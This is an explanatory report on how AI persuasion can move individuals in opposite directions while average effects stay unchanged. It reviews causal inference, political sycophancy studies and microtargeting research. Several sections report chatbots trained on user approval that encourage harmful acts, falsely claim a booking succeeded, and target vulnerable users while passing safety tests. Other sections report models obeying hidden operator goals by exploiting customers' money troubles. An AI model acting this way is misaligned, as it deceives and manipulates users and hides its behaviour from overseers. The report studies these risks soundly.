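# Detecting AI persuasion that moves individuals in opposite directions and leaves the average unchanged

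## What does it mean for persuasion to cancel out in the average?

AI persuasion is the influence that chatbots such as ChatGPT have on what people believe or do. Researchers usually measure it by randomly assigning some people to discuss a question with a chatbot and others to a control group that doesn't, then asking everyone for an opinion and comparing the two groups' averages. The difference is the average effect. When it is close to zero, the natural conclusion is that the chatbot persuaded nobody.

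If a chatbot moved half its users 5 points toward a policy and the other half 5 points away, the average would stay the same even though every user had changed position. This possibility matters more for chatbots than for television advertisements because a chatbot writes a new reply to each person and has a very large audience. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) cites figures showing that ChatGPT had reached 1 billion weekly users by 2026.

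### Two outcomes per person, one of them observed

Suppose a user would rate her support for a carbon tax at 45 out of 100 after talking to a chatbot, and at 40 if she had never talked to it. The individual effect of the conversation on her is the difference, 5 points. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) writes the two outcomes for a person *u* as Y_t(u) with the treatment and Y_c(u) without it, so the individual effect is Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). We can observe only one of the two outcomes, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In his example, a fourth grader spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one, and we see the child's test score only for the programme the child took.

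The standard way around it is to give up on the individual and estimate the average:

average effect = E(Y_t − Y_c) = E(Y_t) − E(Y_c)

where E stands for the mean over the whole population. The right-hand side needs only two means, and these can come from different people, since random assignment makes each group a fair sample of everyone. But the calculation never uses the pairing of outcomes within a person. Write everyone's outcome with the chatbot in one column and everyone's outcome without it in another, then shuffle one of the columns. Both means stay the same, so the average effect does too, while the individual effects change from row to row. That is why an experiment can measure an average effect precisely and still say little about how many people moved.

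Asking each person the same question before and after the conversation shows how it changed their answer only if they would otherwise have answered the same way both times, and people are not that consistent. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, analysed two large online forums in which people answered policy questions on a 0 to 10 scale, discussed them in small groups and answered again. A control group filled in both surveys without the discussion. On a typical question at the 2022 forum, the chance that any two members of the control group were in the same order in both surveys was about 65%, compared with 50% if the order were random. Change that appears without any real influence is a noise floor, and any claim about individual movement has to show more change than that.

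### A thousand users and three influences

Suppose 1,000 chatbot users rate a policy from 0 to 100. Half form a camp with ratings centred on 35, and the other half form a camp centred on 65. The standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, is 15 within each camp. Overall, the mean is 50 and the SD is 21.2. The chatbot then moves every user by exactly 5 points, ignoring the few too near the end of the scale to move that far. It might push the camps outward, away from each other, or pull them inward, toward each other. The direction could also depend on something unrelated to prior opinion, such as whether a user was born on an odd or an even date, with each camp split evenly between the two.

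| Influence on each user | Mean of lower half | Mean of upper half | Overall mean | Overall SD | Gap between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 65 | 50 | 21.2 | 30 |
| 5 points outward | 30 | 70 | 50 | 25.0 | 40 |
| 5 points inward | 40 | 60 | 50 | 18.0 | 20 |
| 5 points up or down by birth date | 35 | 65 | 50 | 21.8 | 30 |

The average effect is zero in every row. What happens to the spread follows from a standard identity about variance, which is the SD squared:

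new variance = old variance + variance of the pushes + 2 × covariance of pushes and prior opinions

The old variance is 450, and the pushes, at 5 points up or down, always add 25. The covariance is positive when people who already rate the policy highly tend to get an upward push. For the outward push it is 75, so the new variance is 450 + 25 + 2 × 75 = 625 and the SD is 25.0. For the inward pull it is −75, so the variance is 325 and the SD is 18.0. For birth dates it is zero, so the variance rises only to 475 and the SD to 21.8. The SD therefore depends mainly on how the direction of the push relates to people's existing views, and much less on how many people the chatbot moved. The SDs of two random samples of 1,000 people from an untouched population would often differ by chance by about as much as the rise from 21.2 to 21.8.

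Even that small rise in the SD disappears if seven users in twelve in each half get an inward push and the other five get an outward one, again regardless of where they sit within their half. The overall mean then stays at 50 and the SD at 21.2, even though every user has moved 5 points.

The last column of the table shows what Conlon and Schwardmann call divergence, the gap in average outcome between people who initially leaned one way and people who initially leaned the other. Divergence distinguishes the outward push from the inward pull, but it stays at 30 when birth dates decide the direction, so it misses that case. It can also grow without anyone moving in opposite directions, if both camps move the same way and one moves further, though the average then moves too.

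Goyal and colleagues measured whether people change places with one another. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of people and checks whether the pair kept its order between the two surveys. It equals 1 if everyone kept their place, even if the whole population shifted or spread apart. People who took part in the discussions kept their order less than the control group did on 97% of the questions in the 2022 forum and 93% in the 2023 one. The variance changed less consistently, rising on 39% of questions at the 2022 forum and falling on the rest. The extra reshuffling was modest. On a typical 2022 question, a pair kept its order about 62% of the time after discussion, against 65% in the control group. But the difference was so consistent across questions that chance is a poor explanation. The discussions were among people rather than with a chatbot, but they show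 that opinions can rearrange themselves without this showing in the mean or the variance.

A moderator is a characteristic of people with which the size or direction of an effect varies. In the example, it is prior opinion or birth date. A researcher who knows the moderator can split the sample by it and find an effect of +5 in one group and −5 in the other. The researcher can also compute a signed effect, which counts a move as positive when it goes toward a side fixed for that person in advance. If that side is the one each person already favored, the average signed effect is +5 for the outward push, −5 for the inward pull, and zero for the birth-date influence. The birth-date influence scores +5 only if the researcher thought to fix the sides by birth date.

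Persuasion in opposite directions is easier to detect when experimenters tell the chatbot what to argue, because they can count a change in belief as positive if it moves toward the assigned position and negative if it moves away. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, instructed a model to advocate one position and recorded participants' beliefs on a 0 to 100 scale before and after. Researchers must fix the assigned position beforehand. If they picked each person's side after seeing which way that person moved, they would count every change as a success, including changes due to noise.

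### When the outcome is yes or no

Opposite effects can be even harder to detect in votes than on opinion scales. Suppose that without a chatbot, 500 of 1,000 voters would back a ballot measure and 500 would oppose it. The chatbot turns 100 supporters into opponents and 100 opponents into supporters. A fifth of the voters have switched, but the count is still 500 to 500. The standard deviation is also unchanged, because for a yes-or-no outcome it depends only on the share of people who say yes. The total for an age group or region is unchanged too if equal numbers within it switch each way.

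Economists sometimes report a persuasion rate, which is the share of people who say yes because of the treatment among those who would otherwise have said no. Here it is 100 out of 500, or 20%, even though the average effect is zero. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) uses a school curriculum reform to explain why the average can be an incomplete measure. Among students who had the new curriculum, the average effect measures only the change in the share who give a reform-aligned answer.

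Elections sometimes come close to this pattern. *How many voters really switch parties in British elections?* (Andersen, 2019) reports that about a quarter of voters changed their minds during the 2015 British campaign, yet no party gained significantly more than the others because the switchers did not move decisively in one direction. *Voter Volatility* (British Election Study, 2019) reports that one in eight people who voted Conservative in 2015 switched to Labour in 2017, while one in eleven Labour voters went the other way. A party's vote total shows only the net result of such switches. They don't always cancel out, as Andersen finds even more movement during the 2017 campaign, with Labour the main beneficiary. These figures also don't measure the effect of campaigning on individuals, because they count everyone who changed over time, including some who would have changed whatever the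 parties had said.

### One message or many

Persuasion can cancel out in the average because people react in opposite ways to the same message, or because they get different messages that push them in opposite directions.

Psychologists have long studied whether one message can move people in opposite directions. They usually call it backlash when people who meet evidence against their view end up holding it more firmly. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) traces the idea through a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, who concluded that people with opposing views could each find support in the same body of evidence. Coppock argues that the idea rests on weak research designs. Across many randomised experiments, Coppock finds that groups who disagree move in the same direction as the information, by a small and similar amount. For example, an argument for immigration slightly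 raises support among both opponents and supporters of immigration. In *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) looked for backlash in three survey experiments, under conditions that should favour it in theory, and found none.

This makes cancellation by opposite reactions look uncommon, at least between the groups that researchers usually compare. It could still happen within those groups, because parallel movement is a finding about group averages, and each group could contain people who moved the opposite way. Coppock also sets aside group cues, which signal which party or group supports a position, and much real political messaging includes them.

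Persuasion can also cancel out without any unusual psychology. If everyone moves a little toward whatever they hear, telling half the users one thing and the other half the opposite is enough. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a debate about the book, the political scientist Andrew Little notes that it generally studies people who see the same information, and that people might diverge if they see different information. Another participant, Jamie Druckman, asks how common general messages still are now that communicators target their audiences. Both points apply more strongly to chatbots, since no two users need ever read the same text.

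Tailoring means adapting a message to what the sender knows or infers about the recipient. Microtargeting is its political use, in which a campaign chooses or writes messages for voters according to their personal data. Tailoring may change only the wording. A campaign for a new railway might stress jobs to one voter and clean air to another, and if the tailoring works, both become more favourable and the average rises. Tailoring may also change which side the message argues for, so that one voter reads the case for the railway and her neighbour reads the case against it. Only this second kind can move both voters while leaving the average unchanged. An experiment that finds tailored wording has a weak effect therefore doesn't show whether a system that switches sides could move people apart. A sycophantic model, which tends to flatter users, agree with them or supply arguments for what they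 already think, could argue opposite sides to opposite camps without anyone instructing it to.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Honest arguments and manipulative ones can both cancel out in the average, and a change of 5 points looks the same in the data whichever of them produced it. Akbulut and colleagues' *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is the part of it that bypasses or degrades the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting the facts, while rational persuasion offers evidence that the person can inspect and reject. The paper also separates harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford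 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes rival accounts that define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and some writers doubt that any definition will fit all the cases.

### When a zero average matters

Persuasion can harm individuals even when the population average doesn't change. If a chatbot persuades 100 people to get a vaccine they would have skipped and another 100 to skip one they would have gotten, the vaccination rate stays the same, but the second hundred are less protected. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, writes that a change with zero average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless'". His example is a product test in which half of users click with the old version and half click with the new one. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have caused everyone who would have clicked to stop and everyone who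 wouldn't have clicked to start. Kallus assumes that one outcome is better for everybody, as staying employed is better than losing a job. But a shift in political opinion from 40 to 45 on an opinion scale is neither a benefit nor a harm in itself, and calling it either one requires another standard, such as whether the new belief is false.

Polarisation is a concern about the population as a whole. In the example of 1,000 users, the outward push widens the gap between the camps from 30 points to 40, while the average stays at 50. If opinions in each half follow a bell curve, the number of users between 40 and 60, who are the most likely to accept a compromise, falls from about 320 to about 230.

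A third objection is that manipulation wrongs each person individually. The Stanford Encyclopedia article describes a common view that manipulation is wrong because it interferes with a person's autonomous decision-making, and that it can be wrong even when the target benefits. On this view, a chatbot that manipulates one person to the left and another to the right has wronged both, even if their shifts cancel out in the average.

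*Deliberation and Net Attitude Change*, by Han, Fishkin and Luskin, makes a serious case that net change matters more for democracy than individual change, because policy does not change if polls and election results stay the same, however many individuals have moved. The paper reviews 22 Deliberative Polls, which survey people before and after organised discussion. Significant net change was far more common than its absence, so discussion did not usually lead to full cancellation. The argument is strongest where a single total decides the outcome. In a parliament elected by constituency, 100 switches to the left in one seat and 100 to the right in another cancel out nationally but may still change who wins both seats.

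Good advice can also move people in opposite directions. Suppose two people estimate a quantity whose true value is 50, and one guesses 35 and the other 65. An adviser who tells both of them the truth raises one guess by 15 and lowers the other by 15. The average stays the same, and both people are better off. Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar effect with a real chatbot. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers. Talking to an ordinary AI model before deciding brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 SD on average, and made them more accurate by 0.12 SD on questions with a correct answer. Correct answers make it possible to tell that the advice was good. A policy question may not have one, and a narrower gap could then come from better information or from a chatbot that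 persuades everyone to adopt its own position in the middle.

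## Why would a model push different users in different directions?

A chatbot can push users in opposite directions without anyone planning it. It may infer a user's politics from her wording and agree with her, or its training may have rewarded whatever won approval from each kind of user. People can also do this deliberately, by instructing a chatbot to argue against whoever is using it or by paying for opposite messages to different audiences.

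These mechanisms affect the gap between the two camps differently. In the example of 1,000 users, a 5-point push outward widened the gap from 30 points to 40, a push inward narrowed it to 20, and a push that depended on birth date left it at 30. If people move toward the side they hear, as Coppock's experiments suggest they usually do, a mechanism's effect on the gap depends on which users hear which side.

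### Agreeing with each user

A sycophantic model tends to side with whoever is using it, which pushes users further toward the views they already hold. It gives supporters of a policy more reasons to support it and opponents more reasons to oppose it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, defines sycophancy more narrowly as inappropriate agreement, or endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment when the context calls for correction or resistance. Agreeing with something true therefore doesn't count as sycophancy. But a political opinion often contains nothing to correct. A model could push a supporter and an opponent of a carbon tax apart by giving each the best case for their own side, without telling either anything false. For divergence, it matters more whether the answers differ between users than whether any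 single answer is wrong.

Researchers first measured political sycophancy by giving a model a short biography of an invented user and asking it a political question. If the answer to the same question changes with the biography, the model is adapting its position to the user. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) credits Ethan Perez and colleagues with identifying the tendency to give the answer a user would prefer, and with evidence that training on human feedback can make it worse. It also cites Wei and colleagues, who found more sycophancy in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions, including on political questions where the prompt described the user as liberal or conservative.

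Models may adapt more to some users than to others. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes an experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel in which models reduced their liberal lean for users who identified as conservative, and accommodated conservatives more than liberals. Unequal pushes in opposite directions don't fully cancel, so they also move the average. If a chatbot moved the upper of two equal-sized camps up 5 points and the lower camp down 2, the gap would widen by 7 points and the average would rise by 1.5.

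A biography mixes two cues, who the user is and what the user thinks. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested these cues separately in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news items, each containing evidence for both a left-leaning and a right-leaning position. Some prompts described the user as one of nine types of American voter, such as "Committed Conservatives", without giving an opinion. Others gave a first-person opinion without an identity. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

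All 13 models shifted toward the position they associated with the user's identity, although the user had expressed no view. The largest shifts, in Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, reached 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. The slant in these comments was also harder to recognise than when the user stated an opinion. The judges flagged 30% of them for treating one position as the only defensible one, compared with 38% when the user stated an opinion. The rate was 18% when the prompt contained neither cue.

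Most models also moved toward the user's stated opinion, but Kimi K2.5 moved away from it, leaning left when the user argued for the right and right when the user argued for the left. The same model could therefore push users away from the political center when it knows their identity and toward it when it knows only their opinion.

Identity also doesn't reliably predict what a person thinks. When a user with the "Committed Conservatives" description expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still shifted almost 7 points to the right. Suppose a chatbot pushes every user 5 points toward the extreme of the camp it infers for them, and infers the wrong camp for one user in five. In each camp of 500, 400 people move outward and 100 move inward, so the gap between the camps widens from 30 points to 36, instead of the 40 it would reach if every inference were correct. If the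 chatbot did no better than chance, the gap would stay at 30, as it does with birth dates, even though everyone had moved 5 points.

How much a chatbot can infer from ordinary use is less clear. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 38 people a chatbot for two weeks and collected an average of 90 queries from each. They then had models explain political topics with and without this history. Participants judged that GPT 4.1 Mini had understood their political views at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. Adding the history made the explanations reflect users' views more closely only when the model had inferred those views correctly, and the increase was roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a 4-point scale.

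Many chatbots also store a summary of what they have learned about a user. Jain and colleagues found that adding this kind of profile raised excessive agreement in personal advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with invented users and 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile just before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the increase came from information about the particular user, not from having a profile in the prompt.

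### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare replies to the same message, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like the ones people preferred. If people prefer replies that agree with them, this training rewards agreement. Since people disagree with one another, the model learns to give them different answers.

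The preference for agreement is modest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human ratings. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. In Community Alignment, which gathered ratings in five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often strongest when the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

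The preference for agreeable replies also depended on who was rating. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, while raters for Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Developers also use AI models to grade replies, and grading instructions can accidentally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 desirable-sounding values that they thought were likely to encourage sycophancy, then asked Claude Opus to write instructions for rewarding them. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps,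 the rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% when the instructions emphasised the values and 36.9% when they suppressed them. This small gap of 3 points had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10.

### Learning which users to manipulate

A model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge it, so training can only teach it what pleases raters in general. When ordinary users give the feedback, by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, the model often has some information about the person judging it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model could learn from this kind of feedback.

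The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Another model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and trained the chatbot on both. The updated chatbot then held new conversations, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising. They did this in four environments.

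| Environment | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a temptation such as gambling or theft | Encouragement | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
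| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Reveals a political view in a question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The political environment comes closest to pushing users in opposite directions, because its users were liberals, conservatives, socialists and members of the alt-right, and the chatbot learned to agree with all of them. It was already fairly sycophantic on these questions before the training, and the training made it more so.

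In those runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy environment more realistic: only some users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot could see a short profile of each user, which described the first group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the second as independent. Even when the first group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour mainly with them and to advise the others normally.

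A model that pushes only a few users can leave the average almost unchanged, even if it pushes them all in the same direction. If 20 of 1,000 users each move 5 points toward a harmful choice and the rest don't move, the overall average moves by 0.1 points. An experiment would need to look at those 20 users specifically to see the effect.

In a follow-up, half of the users were exploitable, and the profiles distinguished them only by favourite colour, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target the exploitable users even faster than when their profiles described them as gullible. As in the birth-date example, a researcher would be unlikely to think of splitting the results this way. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to infer which kind it was talking to from the conversation. It behaved harmfully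 in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

Williams and colleagues also ran standard safety tests on the trained models. In the sycophancy tests, the user suggested an answer to a quiz question, or asked for feedback on a poem or argument they claimed to like or dislike. In the toxicity test, the model completed unfinished sentences. Scores often barely changed, even for models that had learned to exploit everyone. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original model. The tests contained none of the cues that triggered the bad behaviour, such as a gullible user asking for permission to gamble. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

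The simulated users are the main weakness of this evidence. The researchers wrote the prompts that determined which replies these users liked, so the experiment shows what a model can learn if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do. The researchers argue that a small minority would be enough for a model to learn harmful behaviour. Some of the set-ups were also artificial, because the booking tool always failed and harmful actions reliably made users happier.

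The result also comes from 2024 and from a model with 8 billion parameters. Other runs produced similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested part of the question on more capable models in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They gave 15 models the role of a company's customer assistant in 540 everyday decisions with two options. They recorded which option each model recommended, then added a hidden instruction to promote the other one. In one case, a customer had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 travel voucher. Without the instruction, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. With it, the model recommended the voucher and cited the customer's lack of money as a reason.

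Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 exploited customers' distress or money problems to do so. Among the nine open models, customers who mentioned being short of money were 10.4 percentage points more likely to face this kind of pressure than those who said money was not an issue, after subtracting the difference without the instruction. GPT-6.1-sol, one of the newest models tested, promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. An earlier study, *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025), similarly found that models told to persuade used more manipulative emotional appeals when they could see a person's vulnerabilities. Both experiments put the goal in the prompt. They show that models can adapt pressure to the individual without special training, but not that training on users' approval would lead a current model to do so unprompted.

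### Arguing against each user

The business or group that deploys a chatbot, known as its operator, could also instruct it to argue against whatever each user believes. The operator might want to help people practise debating or to moderate extreme opinions. Supporters of a policy would then hear the case against it and opponents the case for it, which would pull both groups inward, toward the middle.

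Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated a similar instruction in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*. They ran 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, with language models playing all the people. Over seven rounds, each simulated person exchanged views with others and rated the statement on a 5-point scale. In most conditions, they also exchanged views with a chatbot that was instructed to agree, disagree or stay neutral. The chatbot received either no information about the person, the person's latest answer, or a profile with details such as religion.

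Personalisation increased the chatbot's influence only when the chatbot took a side. In mixed groups, a neutral chatbot with no information about the person changed the average rating by 0.069 points compared with discussions without a chatbot, and adding personal information made no significant difference. A chatbot instructed to disagree changed the average by 0.123 points without personal information and by 0.211 with a profile. A profile also increased the influence of a chatbot that agreed, but by less. Grisold and Schneider suggest this is because people who already hold an extreme view have no room to move further, and because models tend to agree even without an instruction.

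The simulation measured influence by the change in the average rating for each statement, so it would miss opposite movements that cancel out. This may help explain why disagreeing with the person's actual answer changed the average by only 0.098 points, less than disagreeing without any information. A chatbot that knows the answer can lower supporters' ratings and raise opponents' ratings, which partly cancel in the average, while one that doesn't know it may push everyone the same way. The published averages don't show whether this happened. Since the people were simulated too, the results are better read as hypotheses about human groups than as estimates of how far real opinions would move.

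### Paying for opposite messages

When several sponsors pay for influence, the pattern depends on whom each one reaches. If two rival campaigns each address their own supporters, they produce the outward push, and if each addresses the other side's supporters, they produce the inward pull. If the audience depends on something unrelated to opinion, such as which company's app a person uses, the result resembles the birth-date example. The average stays the same only if the campaigns' total effects cancel out. If one moves 600 users up by 5 points and the other moves 400 down by 5, the average across all 1,000 rises by 1 point.

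Two companies could give the same underlying model opposite hidden instructions, which could lead their chatbots to push users in opposite directions. Jiang and colleagues tested hidden instructions, but with only one goal at a time, so their experiment doesn't show what effect rival sponsors would have together.

A single sponsor can also pay for both sides, and there is a well-documented human case. Between June 2015 and August 2017, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation, ran about 3,500 Facebook advertisements, which cost close to $100,000 according to *'Senator, We Sell Ads'* (2018). Some promoted pages such as Blacktivist, and others promoted Cops Are Heroes. One invited people to protest against a Confederate rally, while another celebrated the Confederate flag as "heritage not hate".

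Ribeiro, Saha and colleagues (2018) studied 485 of the most prominent advertisements from before the 2016 US election in *On Microtargeting Socially Divisive Ads*. In three surveys of 2,886 Americans in total, they asked whether people approved of an advertisement, would report it to Facebook or saw false claims in it. Liberals and conservatives often reacted very differently. Their approval differed on average by about a third of the largest possible difference.

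The researchers then entered the original targeting criteria into Facebook's advertising system to see who would have received each advertisement. The more an audience leaned toward one political side, the more people on that side tended to approve of the advertisement (a correlation of 0.41 for liberals and 0.32 for conservatives) and the less likely they were to report it. This is the outward push, in which each group mostly receives what it already likes. This targeting also made the campaign harder to notice, because the people most likely to object rarely saw the advertisements. The two sides did not get equal attention, since about 82% of the advertisements had audiences more liberal than American Facebook users as a whole.

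Opposite messages can have the same effect on an election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, note that researchers and government investigators generally agree that the Russian campaign aimed to help Donald Trump, partly by encouraging disaffected liberals to abstain or vote for a third party. Stirring up conservatives and discouraging liberals would push the two groups' attitudes apart, but both would help Trump.

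The advertisements are better evidence of what the sponsor intended than of what it achieved. Their average click-through rate was 10.8%, compared with about 0.9% for Facebook advertisements in general, but clicks don't measure changes in attitude. Eady and colleagues looked for such changes by linking repeated surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds, and found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the agency's Twitter accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Because they examined polarisation as well as average positions, it is unlikely that opposite shifts in the two parties cancelled out and hid an effect. But 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw about nine times as many posts as Democrats or independents did. Because the Twitter campaign mostly reached one side, its apparent failure is weak evidence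 of what a system could do if it argued with people on both sides individually.

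## How much persuasive force does tailoring add?

In most experiments that measure changes in opinion, tailoring makes a message little or no more persuasive. In the largest AI study, tailoring added about 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, while conversations with the strongest models moved people by about 9 to 12 points. Some studies find larger gains, and researchers disagree about what the small gains show.

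### What the experiments compare

To measure the gain from tailoring, researchers usually pick one position, such as support for NATO, and try to move everyone toward it. They randomly assign people to groups. A control group reads nothing persuasive, a second group reads a generic message written or chosen without personal data, and a third reads messages tailored to each person's own profile. Some experiments add a fourth group, whose messages are tailored to someone else's profile.

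The difference between the tailored group and the control group is the total effect of the message, including any arguments that would convince almost anyone. Only the comparison with the generic message shows what tailoring adds. If people in the wrong-profile group respond just as well to a message written for somebody else, the fit between message and reader isn't what persuaded them. But a mismatched message can also be less persuasive than a generic one, so a gap between matched and mismatched messages doesn't show that tailoring works better than a generic message.

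The measured benefit of tailoring also depends on which generic message it is compared with. An advertisement picked at random is easier to beat than the one that did best in earlier tests, which a competent campaign would show to everyone if it didn't tailor its messages.

### Why similar reactions limit the gain

Suppose a campaign has two advertisements, A and B, for the same policy. A raises support by 6 points among younger voters and 4 points among older ones, and B does the reverse. If the two groups are the same size, showing either advertisement to everyone raises average support by 5 points. Showing each group the advertisement that works better on it raises the average by 6, so tailoring adds 1 point. If the effects were 5.2 and 4.8 points instead of 6 and 4, tailoring would add only 0.2 points.

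It doesn't help if one group is simply easier to persuade. If A moves younger voters by 8 points and older voters by 2, while B moves them by 7 and 1, then A is the better choice for both groups and tailoring adds nothing. The gain depends on whether the best message differs from person to person:

gain from tailoring = E[max over k of τ_k(x)] − max over k of E[τ_k(x)]

Here τ_k(x) is the average effect of message k on people with profile x, and E is the mean over everyone's profiles. Before the minus sign, people get the message that works best for their profile, while after it everyone gets the single message that works best overall.

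Tailoring can't make a campaign less persuasive if the campaign knows every message's effects exactly. In practice, the campaign has to estimate those effects or have a language model guess from a profile what will work. A poor guess can make a tailored message less persuasive than a generic one.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, looked for differences between audiences in 59 experiments during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they showed campaign advertisements to some people and a car insurance advertisement to others, then asked about the candidates. The experiments covered 49 campaign advertisements and 34,000 people. On a 5-point scale, an advertisement moved ratings of the candidate it promoted or attacked by an average of 0.05 points in the intended direction. The standard deviation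 of the effects across experiments was 0.07 points. Vote intentions moved by 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

Democrats, Republicans and independents reacted similarly. The effect on candidate ratings was 0.035 points larger among Democrats than among Republicans, with a standard error of the same size, so chance could easily explain the difference. Coppock and colleagues conclude that large opposite effects do not explain the small averages.

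When the researchers split each experiment by party and by whether people lived in a battleground state, the effects on candidate ratings varied more than chance would explain (P = 0.0002, the probability of seeing at least this much variation by chance alone). The evidence of variation was weaker for vote intentions (P = 0.0961). *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects the original article's figure of 0.96, which would have suggested almost no variation beyond chance. The differences were still small, and a campaign gains little from knowing a voter's party if an advertisement works about equally well on everyone.

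### Matching advertisements to voters

In 2023, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues found a larger gain from tailoring in a study of ads about policies instead of presidential candidates. *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, from MIT News, reports that more than 23,000 people took part in a first round of experiments on either a US immigration bill or universal basic income. Each person in the treatment groups watched one of many video ads. The researchers used the results to train a machine-learning model that predicted which ad would work best on which kind of person.

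They then divided more than 5,000 people into four groups. One saw an advertisement the model chose for them, one saw the advertisement that performed best in the first round, one saw an advertisement picked at random, and a control group received only basic information. Choosing advertisements by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best performer. Using more characteristics added nothing.

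The 70% gain is relative, so if the best single advertisement moved people by 2 points, the matched ones would move them by 3.4. The advantage differed substantially between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment about a less common kind of campaign.

The matching may have worked because the researchers had already measured how thousands of people reacted to each advertisement. Real campaigns rarely have such data. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a company can see whether its advertisements sell products, but reliable information about attitudes and votes is much harder to get. If a language model is given only a voter's profile, its prediction of what will persuade that voter is a guess.

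### Giving GPT-4 a profile

The first large tests of whether a language model could make that guess used OpenAI's GPT-4. Newer models have long since surpassed it, so the tests are outdated as measures of what AI can do, but their designs still help in judging later results.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) used all four of the groups described above. Its 8,587 American participants first reported ten attributes, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words for each person outside the control group, arguing for a position on one of four issues. The prompt for a tailored message included one to nine of the reader's attributes and an instruction to use them without mentioning them. The prompt for a wrongly tailored message included attributes that weren't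 the reader's, and the prompt for a generic message included none.

| Issue | Reader's own profile | Wrong profile | No profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Average across issues | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

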